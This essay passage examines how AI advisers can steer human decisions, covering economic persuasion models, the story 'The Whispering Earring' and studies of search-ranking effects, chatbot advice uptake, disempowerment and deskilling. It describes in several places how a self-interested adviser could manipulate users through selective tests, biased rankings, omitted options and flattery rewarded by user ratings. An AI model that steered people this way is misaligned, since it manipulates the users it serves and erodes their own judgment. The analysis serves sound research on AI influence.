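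An advisory superintelligence could see far more than eight options. If its interests differed from its users', they could lose heavily by trusting it, and if they sensibly distrusted it, they would reject a lot of good advice. In the model, teaching the responder to evaluate proposals helps both sides, at least up to a point, because the responder accepts more of the good ones. It would also help both sides if the adviser made a binding commitment to offer only policies that benefit the responder.

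Requiring a menu of options is a less reliable remedy. If the proposer must offer two policies and the responder can't judge either, she can pick one at random, which gives her an even chance of avoiding the worst one. She can then reasonably accept when there are up to six policies in all, instead of three. But in the version where she has a one-in-four chance of being able to judge, a menu of two lowers the acceptance rate from about a third to about a quarter once there are eight or more policies. The menu's value depends on how much of the whole range it covers, so a ministry would get little reassurance from an AI adviser that had considered ten thousand plans for an economy and listed three.

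The trap arises only if the proposer has a stake in the outcome. The disinterested Predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe would not favour any policy. But its users would need good reason to believe that, since a suspicious responder rejects honest proposals too. The responder in this model is also unusually wary. A self-interested adviser would have much more influence over someone who always took the top item on a list.

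### Choosing what people find out

An adviser can also influence a decision by choosing which facts to look for. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. The judge wants only to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation and can choose any test, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the test works.

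Take 100 defendants, of whom 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, she convicts 30. The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect one:

1. He designs a test that comes out "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for some number n of the innocent ones.
2. When the judge sees "guilty", the chance that the defendant really is guilty is 30/(30 + n).
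3. She convicts as long as this is at least 1/2, so n can be as high as 30.
4. The test therefore comes out "guilty" for 60 defendants, and she convicts them all.

The other 40 get the result "innocent", which is always correct. To get these numbers, the test has to mislabel 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, or three in seven. The judge knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent, but she can't tell which half. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so she has gained nothing from the process, like the voter who approved a budget of 8.

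The prosecutor can obtain convictions in a share of cases equal to the prior chance of guilt divided by the judge's threshold, which is how probable guilt must be before she convicts. Here that share is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Robertson extends the example to a loss-averse judge, who minds convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one. If she values a correct verdict at 1, a wrongful acquittal at 0 and a wrongful conviction at −2, her threshold rises to 3/4, and the prosecutor can get convictions in only 40% of cases. People can protect themselves somewhat by demanding stronger evidence before doing something they might badly regret, though they will then miss some chances worth taking.

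An employer who supplied Ruth's adviser and wanted fewer disputes could use the same method. Suppose silence is best for the employee in 30 of 100 quarrels, and employees stay silent when it's at least 50% likely to be best. The employer could have the adviser run a "risk check" that gives a warning in those 30 cases and in 30 others. The adviser would then keep 60 employees quiet without lying or making threats, even if every employee knew exactly how accurate the check was.

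In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) combine this kind of persuasion with the power to write the proposal. They find that when the two sides are likely enough to disagree, the proposer gains by revealing only part of the truth and can use control of the agenda more effectively.

The prosecutor commits himself to a test before he sees the result. An AI company does something similar when it releases a model with fixed weights, and *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats a release this way. But a company can fix a model's behaviour without outsiders knowing what it is. If the judge wrongly believed that the test was strict, the prosecutor could use one that came out "guilty" for everybody, and she would convict all 100. So 60 is the limit only against a judge who understands the test, and few users understand their adviser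 that well.

### When rival advisers' biases cancel

The obvious way to counter a prosecutor's influence is to add a defence lawyer who can order a different test. Collina and colleagues find that rival advisers with different biases can together serve a user as well as one unbiased adviser would, provided that some weighted sum of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's own.

They give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each backed by a different drug company. Every AI favours better treatments, but also its backer's drugs. If we average their goals, each company's drugs get the same small bonus, so the bonus doesn't affect how the drugs compare. That leaves the doctor's own goal of treating the patient well.

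If the condition holds and a conversation with a perfectly aligned AI could teach the doctor which treatment is best, she can also learn this from the biased AIs in every equilibrium. If she tests all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best, the result holds approximately even without the assumption about what a conversation could teach her. The companies then have to compete for her, much as the rival superintendents competed for the voter.

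Collina and colleagues also tested whether the condition is realistic. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for a human's values, and under up to 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted mixture of the AIs came much closer to the original than any one of them did. However, rewordings of a prompt tend to miss its meaning in different directions, which makes it easier for a mixture to come close. Their comparison of language models' answers with real people's answers to opinion polls is more convincing. Mixtures again did better than single models, though even the best mixture may not be very close to people's answers.

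*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) takes the question further, to markets whose users have different values.

Competition can't cancel a bias that all the advisers share. If every AI company gains when people consult AI more often, any weighted sum of their goals will include that interest. Ruth could ask five advisers whether she relies on them too much and not get a disinterested answer from any of them.

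### A small push on many people

So far the people in these models have chosen whatever looked best to them. Real choices are less regular, and a common way to model this is to give each option a *pull* and make the chance of choosing it proportional to exp(pull), where exp is the exponential function:

chance of option i = exp(pull of i) / sum of exp(pull) over all the options

AI researchers call this rule *softmax*, and economists call it *quantal response*. Collina and colleagues use it to model a user who usually, but not always, picks the best option.

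Suppose people in Ruth's position feel a pull of 0 toward asking a sincere question, 1 toward not replying, and 1 toward sending a rebuttal. The exponentials of these pulls are 1, 2.72 and 2.72, which add up to 6.44, so the question's share is 1/6.44, or about 16%. Now suppose an adviser ranks the question first and this adds 2 to its pull. Its exponential rises to 7.39, the total rises to 12.83, and its share becomes 58%.

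| Reply | Pull before | Share before | Pull after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0 | 16% | 2 | 58% |
| No reply | 1 | 42% | 1 | 21% |
| Rebuttal | 1 | 42% | 1 | 21% |

No user has lost an option, and about one in five will still send the rebuttal. No finite pull could bring the share who ask the question to 100%. But if ten million people use the adviser, about 5.8 million will now ask the question, up from 1.6 million. If they choose independently, chance will rarely move that total by more than about 3,000 either way, so the adviser's owner can predict it almost exactly, even without being able to predict what Ruth will do.

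Much weaker pushes also matter at this scale. Adding only 0.1 to the question's pull would raise its share by a little over one percentage point. Ruth could not notice this, but about 136,000 people out of ten million would act differently. The company that runs the adviser could easily detect the effect by comparing large groups of users who had seen different rankings, but users usually can't make that comparison themselves.

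The adviser can also raise the question's share by leaving an option out. If the adviser never mentioned staying silent, and people didn't think of it, the share would rise from 16% to 27% with no extra pull. With the extra pull of 2, it would reach 73%.

This bears on Neville's complaint that a God who arranges the possibilities leaves creatures with a stacked deck. An adviser's owner could have almost complete control over the combined outcome of many people's choices, even if each choice remained free in the ordinary sense that the person could have chosen otherwise.

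The size of the push is invented here, and only experiments can show how strongly a real ranking moves people. The rule also implies that advice has little effect on people who are strongly against an option. If someone felt a pull of −5 toward the question, adding 2 would raise the chance that they asked it only from about 0.1% to 0.9%. The assumption that everyone gets a push in the same direction fits AI advisers better than human ones. Ten thousand human counsellors have different prejudices, which partly cancel out, but a single model can give every conversation the same slant.

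### "The Whispering Earring"

In Romer and Rosenthal's model the voter's ideal budget stays at 4, and nothing the prosecutor does changes how the judge weighs a wrongful conviction. But years of daily advice may change what a person wants. The best-known treatment of that problem is "The Whispering Earring", a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander (Scott, 2012, *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*).

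The earring whispers advice, always in the form "Better for you if you...". Its first advice to any new wearer is to take it off. If she ignores this, the earring never repeats it and starts to help with her decisions. It has no goals of its own, and tells each wearer what will make her happiest, even if that means doing a poor job at work and going home to bed. Its advice isn't perfect, but it is always better than what she would have decided alone. Of the 274 wearers on record, none regretted following its advice, and those who disobeyed always regretted it.

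At first the earring advises only on major decisions. Later it suggests when to sleep and what to have for breakfast. Finally it switches to a language of hisses and clicks that each stand for a muscle movement, and the wearer learns to respond by reflex. She usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large family. But the priests who prepare dead wearers for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain people use to deliberate, has wasted away. A sage questions the earring for two hours and then advises the city to lock it up.

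Readers usually take the story to mean that people who hand over their decisions, even to a perfect adviser, eventually lose themselves. According to a commenter on frontpage, a site that reposts Hacker News discussions, Alexander later wrote that he had instead meant "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself". Another commenter answers that the story doesn't support this reading, because someone who made equally good decisions with her own brain would be exercising it, so it would not waste away.

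*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, an essay from 2026, argues that if the wearer still behaves like herself after her neocortex has gone, her memories and character must now be in the earring, so she has moved rather than died. It also argues that effort is not valuable for its own sake. People with attention disorders who take stimulants don't usually feel that the drug has replaced them, since it helps them do what they already wanted, and nobody consciously controls each muscle even without an earring. The essay treats the earring's opening warning as a sign of honesty, because an earring that wanted to trap people would have kept quiet.

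A reader of the essay replies that the earring makes better decisions than the wearer would, so what goes on inside it is not her way of thinking. If the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a chess program's moves, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. This seems right about activities that people value partly because they do them themselves, but it has less force for a tax return. The essay's argument about where the memories went also relies on the story being consistent about brains, which a fable need not be.

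Some of Alexander's early readers thought the shrunken brain was an unfair way to make good advice look sinister. The story doesn't need it. Suppose the wearer's brain stays healthy, but she never again makes a choice that she could get wrong. One commenter on frontpage argues that people form their values partly through trial and regret, so without regret she would have no values of her own for the earring to serve. This is a serious worry about a child, but it goes too far for an adult who already has values when she puts the earring on. Another commenter points out that people want incompatible things, such as cake and fitness. The earring would have to decide which want counts as the wearer's happiness, and after years of its advice she might have only the want it had chosen.

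The lack of regret is also weaker evidence than it looks. To regret a decision, a wearer has to judge it, and the longer she wears the earring, the less she judges for herself. Similarly, an AI company could not learn from a survey of satisfied long-term users whether its adviser had served the values those users started with.

Like the earring, real advisers don't need to command anyone, and people can easily go from asking about a job offer to asking about breakfast. In *Sadly the whispering earring*, Dentosal describes using Claude as a diary for a few months and finally doing things put off for years. Dentosal would ask Claude for feedback on job offers but not let it choose between them, and wonders whether it works like training wheels or like a substitute for a muscle. The evidence on lost skill comes from studies of other people who rely on such tools.

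Unlike the earring in the story, no existing adviser is always right, and none is certain to have only the user's goals. That makes giving up one's judgment riskier than it is in the story, because the user needs that judgment to catch mistakes. But mistakes also give people a reason to keep checking, which the earring's wearers never had.

One of the story's first readers proposed wearing the earring for only a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever suggested something with no plausible reason behind it. The earring doesn't explain its advice, so that reader would have to guess the reasons. Ruth, who can ask her adviser for its reasons, could also write her own list of replies before she looks at its ranking. That would take her a few minutes each time, and the adviser's list would probably be better than hers on most days.

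## What happens when AI ranks or narrows people's options?

The push of 2 that raised the share of people asking a sincere question from 16% to 58% was an invented number. Researchers have measured how strongly real rankings push people, mostly using search engines, which order the options but leave users free to click on any of them.

### How much does order alone do?

Epstein and Robertson published the best-known measurements in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* in 2015. In five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters from the United States and India, they found that search rankings favouring one candidate could shift voting preferences by 20% or more.

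Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, applied the method to topics other than elections. In their first experiment, 378 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about artificial intelligence read a short case for it and a short case against it, then chose a side. Next they had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real web pages. One group saw the pages most favourable to AI first, another saw the least favourable first, and a control group saw the two kinds alternate. Then everyone chose a side again.

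Of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking, 124 favoured the side it promoted before seeing it, and 155 did afterwards. Epstein and Li report a 25% increase, because 155 is 25% more than 124, but the share of the whole group rose from 50% to 63%. In the last section's model, an extra pull of about 0.5, a quarter of the invented push, would produce the same rise. Further experiments on fracking and on whether people are born gay found increases of 30.9% and 17.8%.

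These participants had no settled opinion, their answers had no consequences, and the data date from 2016. More than a third of the people shown biased rankings in the first experiment noticed the bias, but noticing may not help much. In one of the 2015 experiments, the 8.6% who noticed it shifted further, on average, than the rest.

It is less clear that order itself causes the shift. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, concluded from a preregistered experiment that order effects may not be the mechanism. Their exploratory analyses suggested that people instead adopt the majority view among the results they examine. Someone who opens only the top four pages of a biased list, for example, has read four pages on the same side. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) fits this explanation, because a ranking's bias predicted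 changes of opinion only when people had clicked on at least one result. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) found that the level of bias had no effect on attitudes. Epstein and Li cite many successful replications, so the disagreement remains open. Studies that find no effect are also harder to publish, which probably makes the average published shift too large.

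If Draws and colleagues are right, ranking matters most when a list is longer than anyone will read. Ruth can read three possible replies in a minute, so their order may affect her little, apart from the reasons given for it. A minister with forty budget options will probably read only the top few, so ranking an option low is nearly the same as leaving it out.

AI advisers usually give an answer as well as a list. In the first experiment of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, adding an answer box to biased search results raised the shift in votes from 44.1% to 48.7%, a small difference that chance could explain. But people with the box clicked on about a fifth fewer results, so they checked less. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, studied the short extracts that search engines show above their results. Users tended to adopt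 the extract's position on topics such as school uniforms, and they also adopted its way of evaluating the question. The reasons an adviser gives for its rankings might change Ruth's standards in the same way.

It matters morally whether Ruth responds to the adviser's reasons or to an option's position in the list. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish persuading people with good reasons from manipulating them through their biases and mental shortcuts, much as Anthropic does. Ruth might choose the question because the reasons convinced her, or because she habitually takes whatever comes first. The screen would look the same in both cases, and El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice. An intermediate case is taking the first option unread because the adviser's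 first choice has usually turned out well, which is a fairly reasonable shortcut. Shuffling the list for some users could help designers see whether their choices follow the reasons or the positions.

The ranking system can also be sensitive to order. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent chose whichever product came first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% when it had little else to go on. If Ruth types in her own three ideas with the rebuttal at the top, the adviser may favor the rebuttal partly because it comes first. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports stronger position bias among humans than among AI agents when both chose from randomly ordered lists. It also warns that a small bias can have large effects when many agents see one another's choices, because they may all converge on whatever happened to be at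 the top early on.

### One recommendation or several options?

An adviser could also shorten Ruth's list and let her choose from what is left. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this idea with 1,600 people and a computer game. A fire spreads across a forest of 100 squares, and at each step the player picks one burning square to put out. An AI trained on the game narrows the choice:

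1. It scores every burning square, with 1 for the best and 0 for the worst.
2. It keeps the best square, along with any other whose score comes within a fixed margin of the best. (It also adds a little randomness to the scores.)
3. The player picks one of these squares and can't select any other.

If four squares score 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0, a margin of 0.1 leaves the player the top two. A margin of 1 leaves all four, which is the same as playing without help. A margin of 0 leaves only the best, so the AI is in effect playing the game.

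Players did best with a margin of about 0.1. Their results were about 30% better than those of people playing alone and 2.3% better than the AI's. The game counts squares lost to fire, so for every 100 squares that unaided players lost, the AI alone would lose about 72, and players with the narrowed choice about 70.

So the players added something that the AI lacked, but nearly all of their improvement came from the AI's removal of bad options. Straitouri and colleagues contrast their system with ones that let people ignore the advice. By that standard, their system does more than rank options, because it also limits which ones people can choose. The experiment doesn't show how well the players would have done if the AI had only marked the bad squares and left them available.

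It was also a toy game, as Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge. A more basic difficulty is that the designers test different margins and keep the one with the best average result. If the AI became so good that the players' choices only made the results worse, this procedure would set the margin to 0 and leave people with nothing to choose. A designer who wanted people to keep a choice would then need a reason other than the score.

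Tim Miller proposed nearly the opposite design in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In what he calls *evaluative AI*, the system need not recommend anything. It can help filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the user decides which one to examine and then asks for the evidence for and against it. Ruth might ask about the rebuttal and learn that it would correct two errors in the colleague's email but also prolong the quarrel in front of the chair.

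*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this approach with more familiar ones in two experiments. People made more accurate decisions with evidence alone than with a recommendation and an explanation. They were less likely to accept the AI's advice when it was wrong (*over-reliance*), but slightly more likely to reject good advice (*under-reliance*).

This comparison does not show whether either design is better than no AI, or whether a recommendation still does harm when evidence comes with it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) therefore added a group without AI and a group that got both a recommendation and evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) assigned people in Britain to five groups and included 290 of them in the analysis. Participants judged whether a text contained a certain theme. One group worked alone, and another explored evidence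 without a recommendation. The other three groups got a yes-or-no recommendation, which came by itself for one group, with an explanation for another, and with a tool for exploring other interpretations for the third.

The title gives the main result. Suppose two people each sort 100 emails, 50 of them hostile. The first spots 45 of the hostile emails but also mistakes 15 harmless ones for hostile. The second spots only 35 but mistakes just 5 harmless ones for hostile. Both sort 80 emails correctly, and by the usual statistical measure they are equally good at telling the two kinds apart. But the first is too quick to see hostility, and the second is too slow. An adviser's design can shift people toward one kind of error or the other without changing their accuracy, so a test that counted only correct answers would miss the shift.

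The two results conflict on whether people are more accurate without a recommendation, though the tasks differed. Even if they are, someone has to choose which evidence to show. An adviser that recommends nothing can still steer people through that choice, as the prosecutor does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

### Do people follow the advice, and does it help them?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice.

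In the control group, 59.5% said they followed a chatbot's advice about a hobby, so some of the 75.6% probably reflects how easy it is to say yes, or how easy some of the advice was to follow. The difference of 16 percentage points is better evidence that people take a chatbot's advice seriously. The trial had no group with human advisers, so it doesn't show whether a friend would have had more or less influence.

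People followed consequential advice about as often as trivial advice. More than 60% said they had followed advice that was hard to reverse or took a lot of time to carry out, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had followed the advice they got. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people don't adjust their trust to what is at stake. But the advice seems to have been mostly sensible. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed those before anyone saw them. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether people would have rejected bad advice about something important.

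The trial detected no lasting benefit from the advice. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who discussed a hobby, and the two groups were about the same at the follow-up. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking with a chatbot improves people's well-being in the moment. The findings are compatible if a pleasant conversation on almost any subject lifts people's mood for a while. They suggest that how often people take an adviser's suggestions is a poor measure of how much the adviser helps them.

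The evidence on personalisation conflicts. In the British trial, giving the model people's questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people with personalised chatbots took up less advice than others in the first session. Uptake then rose from session to session in every group, and people whose chatbot had their survey answers caught up with the rest. Perhaps people are put off at first by a chatbot that has a lot of information about them, although they did not rate the personalised versions as creepier. The rise over time may matter more than the conflict, because it means that a single-conversation trial could underestimate the influence of an adviser that someone consults every day.

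Regular use can also change whom people want to consult. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, on personal, impersonal or open topics. Before and after, they said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. According to the paper's full title, AI emotional support shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen it. This is some evidence for the worry behind "The Whispering Earring", that following an adviser changes what a person wants. But a preference about whom to talk to is very different from a person's basic values.

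An adviser without authority can also weaken the influence of one who has it. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave randomly chosen patients access to a health chatbot. Doctors prescribed less, and the drop was largest among those who had prescribed heavily before. The doctors reported that these patients described their symptoms more clearly, but the patients were less satisfied with the visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. Whether this is good depends on the treatment, since patients can refuse useful drugs as well as useless ones. The result shows that an adviser can affect the behavior of people it never deals with directly. If Ruth's adviser persuaded her to send a question, it would also affect the colleague's next email.

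### What people hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use an AI outside experiments. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. In Ruth's case, the adviser might assure her that the colleague has always hated her, tell her that he deserves to be humiliated, or write a cutting email that she sends without thinking. Sharma and colleagues mostly rated a conversation's *potential* to disempower, because it is rarely possible to tell from a conversation what a person's values are.

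Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. A conversation about a quarrel with a colleague is closer to the relationships category.

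Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief with the AI's support, and in 0.018% they had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Those in the second group had typically sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the AI and regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their intuition. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot.

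The AI seldom imposed itself on users. They asked it what to say, whether they were in the wrong, and whether a partner was abusive, and they rarely argued with its answers. An adviser could follow the rule that Ruth makes every decision and sends every email herself and still end up deciding everything, because the rule doesn't stop her from asking it to.

Among the conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower them also got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, and these signs often included regret. A company that trained its adviser on such ratings could therefore reward it for some of the harm. Sharma and colleagues tested one *preference model*, a system that AI companies use in training to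 predict which answers are better. On 360 prompts written to provoke disempowering answers, using this model to choose answers did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

All these rates warrant caution. The classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so it could be within one level and still mistake a moderate case for a severe one. The study also doesn't compare AI advice with human advice. Friends also draft break-up messages and often call someone's former partner a narcissist on very little evidence.

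Flattering advice may also leave people with less practice in handling conflict. Cheng, a researcher quoted in Stanford (2026), worries that people will lose social skills because AI makes it so easy to avoid friction with others. Her team found that a model became more critical when told to start its answer with "wait a minute". That instruction would be an easy way to improve Ruth's adviser, but it wouldn't give Ruth practice in dealing with her colleague.

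### Do people lose their skills?

The best evidence on lost skill comes from studies of doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. The AI draws a box around a suspicious spot on the screen without ranking anything, and the doctor decides what to do.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland performed without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was an observational study of 1,443 examinations, so a change in the mix of patients might explain part of the fall.

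Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | After giving it up |
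|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no clear change in either group between the first and last phases, so the doctors apparently neither learned from the AI nor lost skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured how they did without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss might therefore come from a habit of looking less carefully, which fades once the AI is gone. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors, who found no more polyps with AI than without it, never relied on it much and so had little to lose.

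The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss, though it makes one as large as the central Polish estimate unlikely for the experienced doctors. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so we can learn very little about them individually. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that training with AI improved doctors' later performance, but they studied only six doctors.

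If Pedersen and colleagues are right about timing, the results count against the proposal to wear the earring for only a day or two a week. The Polish doctors were in roughly that position. They had AI for some patients and not for others, and they did worse without it. Ruth's plan to write her own replies before looking at the adviser's list might work better, because she would have to do the whole task each time. None of these studies tested a routine like hers.

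People can lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They would count such a loss as disempowering only if people needed the skill to see their situation accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. By that standard, Ruth could safely forget how to format a table, but losing the ability to tell whether an email was cruel would be more serious.

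### What would change with a far more capable adviser?

A far more capable AI adviser could probably influence people without commanding them, since much weaker systems already do. The strength of that influence is harder to predict. People would have good reason to follow better advice more often, but they might also become warier of a system they could not check.

Most of these experiments also depend on somebody knowing the right answer. Straitouri and colleagues could count the squares that burned, and researchers can check whether a text contains a theme. If an adviser recommended a plan for an economy that no economist could fully evaluate, researchers could still measure whether ministers accepted it, but not whether they should have. Researchers could wait for the results, but they couldn't compare them with those of another plan, because a country can't try both at once.

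The experiments on search rankings gave everyone in a group the same list, and the British trial personalised its advice using only some questionnaire answers. A much more capable system could work out which wording or order would influence Ruth in particular, and use a different one on the colleague. Comparing the average effects of two fixed rankings would not measure this ability.

Another gap in the evidence is that nobody has observed people who have spent ten years with an adviser that is nearly always better than they are. Those people would have few chances to catch its mistakes, and so would get little practice at it. The longest of the chatbot experiments with a stated length lasted four weeks. The Norwegian doctors used a tool that did not make the experienced ones any better, so the medical results may be a poor guide to how people would respond to such an adviser.

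Finally, small effects are hard to detect. In the last section's example, a push of 0.1 raised the share who asked the question by a little over one percentage point. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need about 11,500 people in each of two groups, or ten times as many as took part in the whole British trial. Recruiting that many people for a single question would be expensive for an outside researcher.
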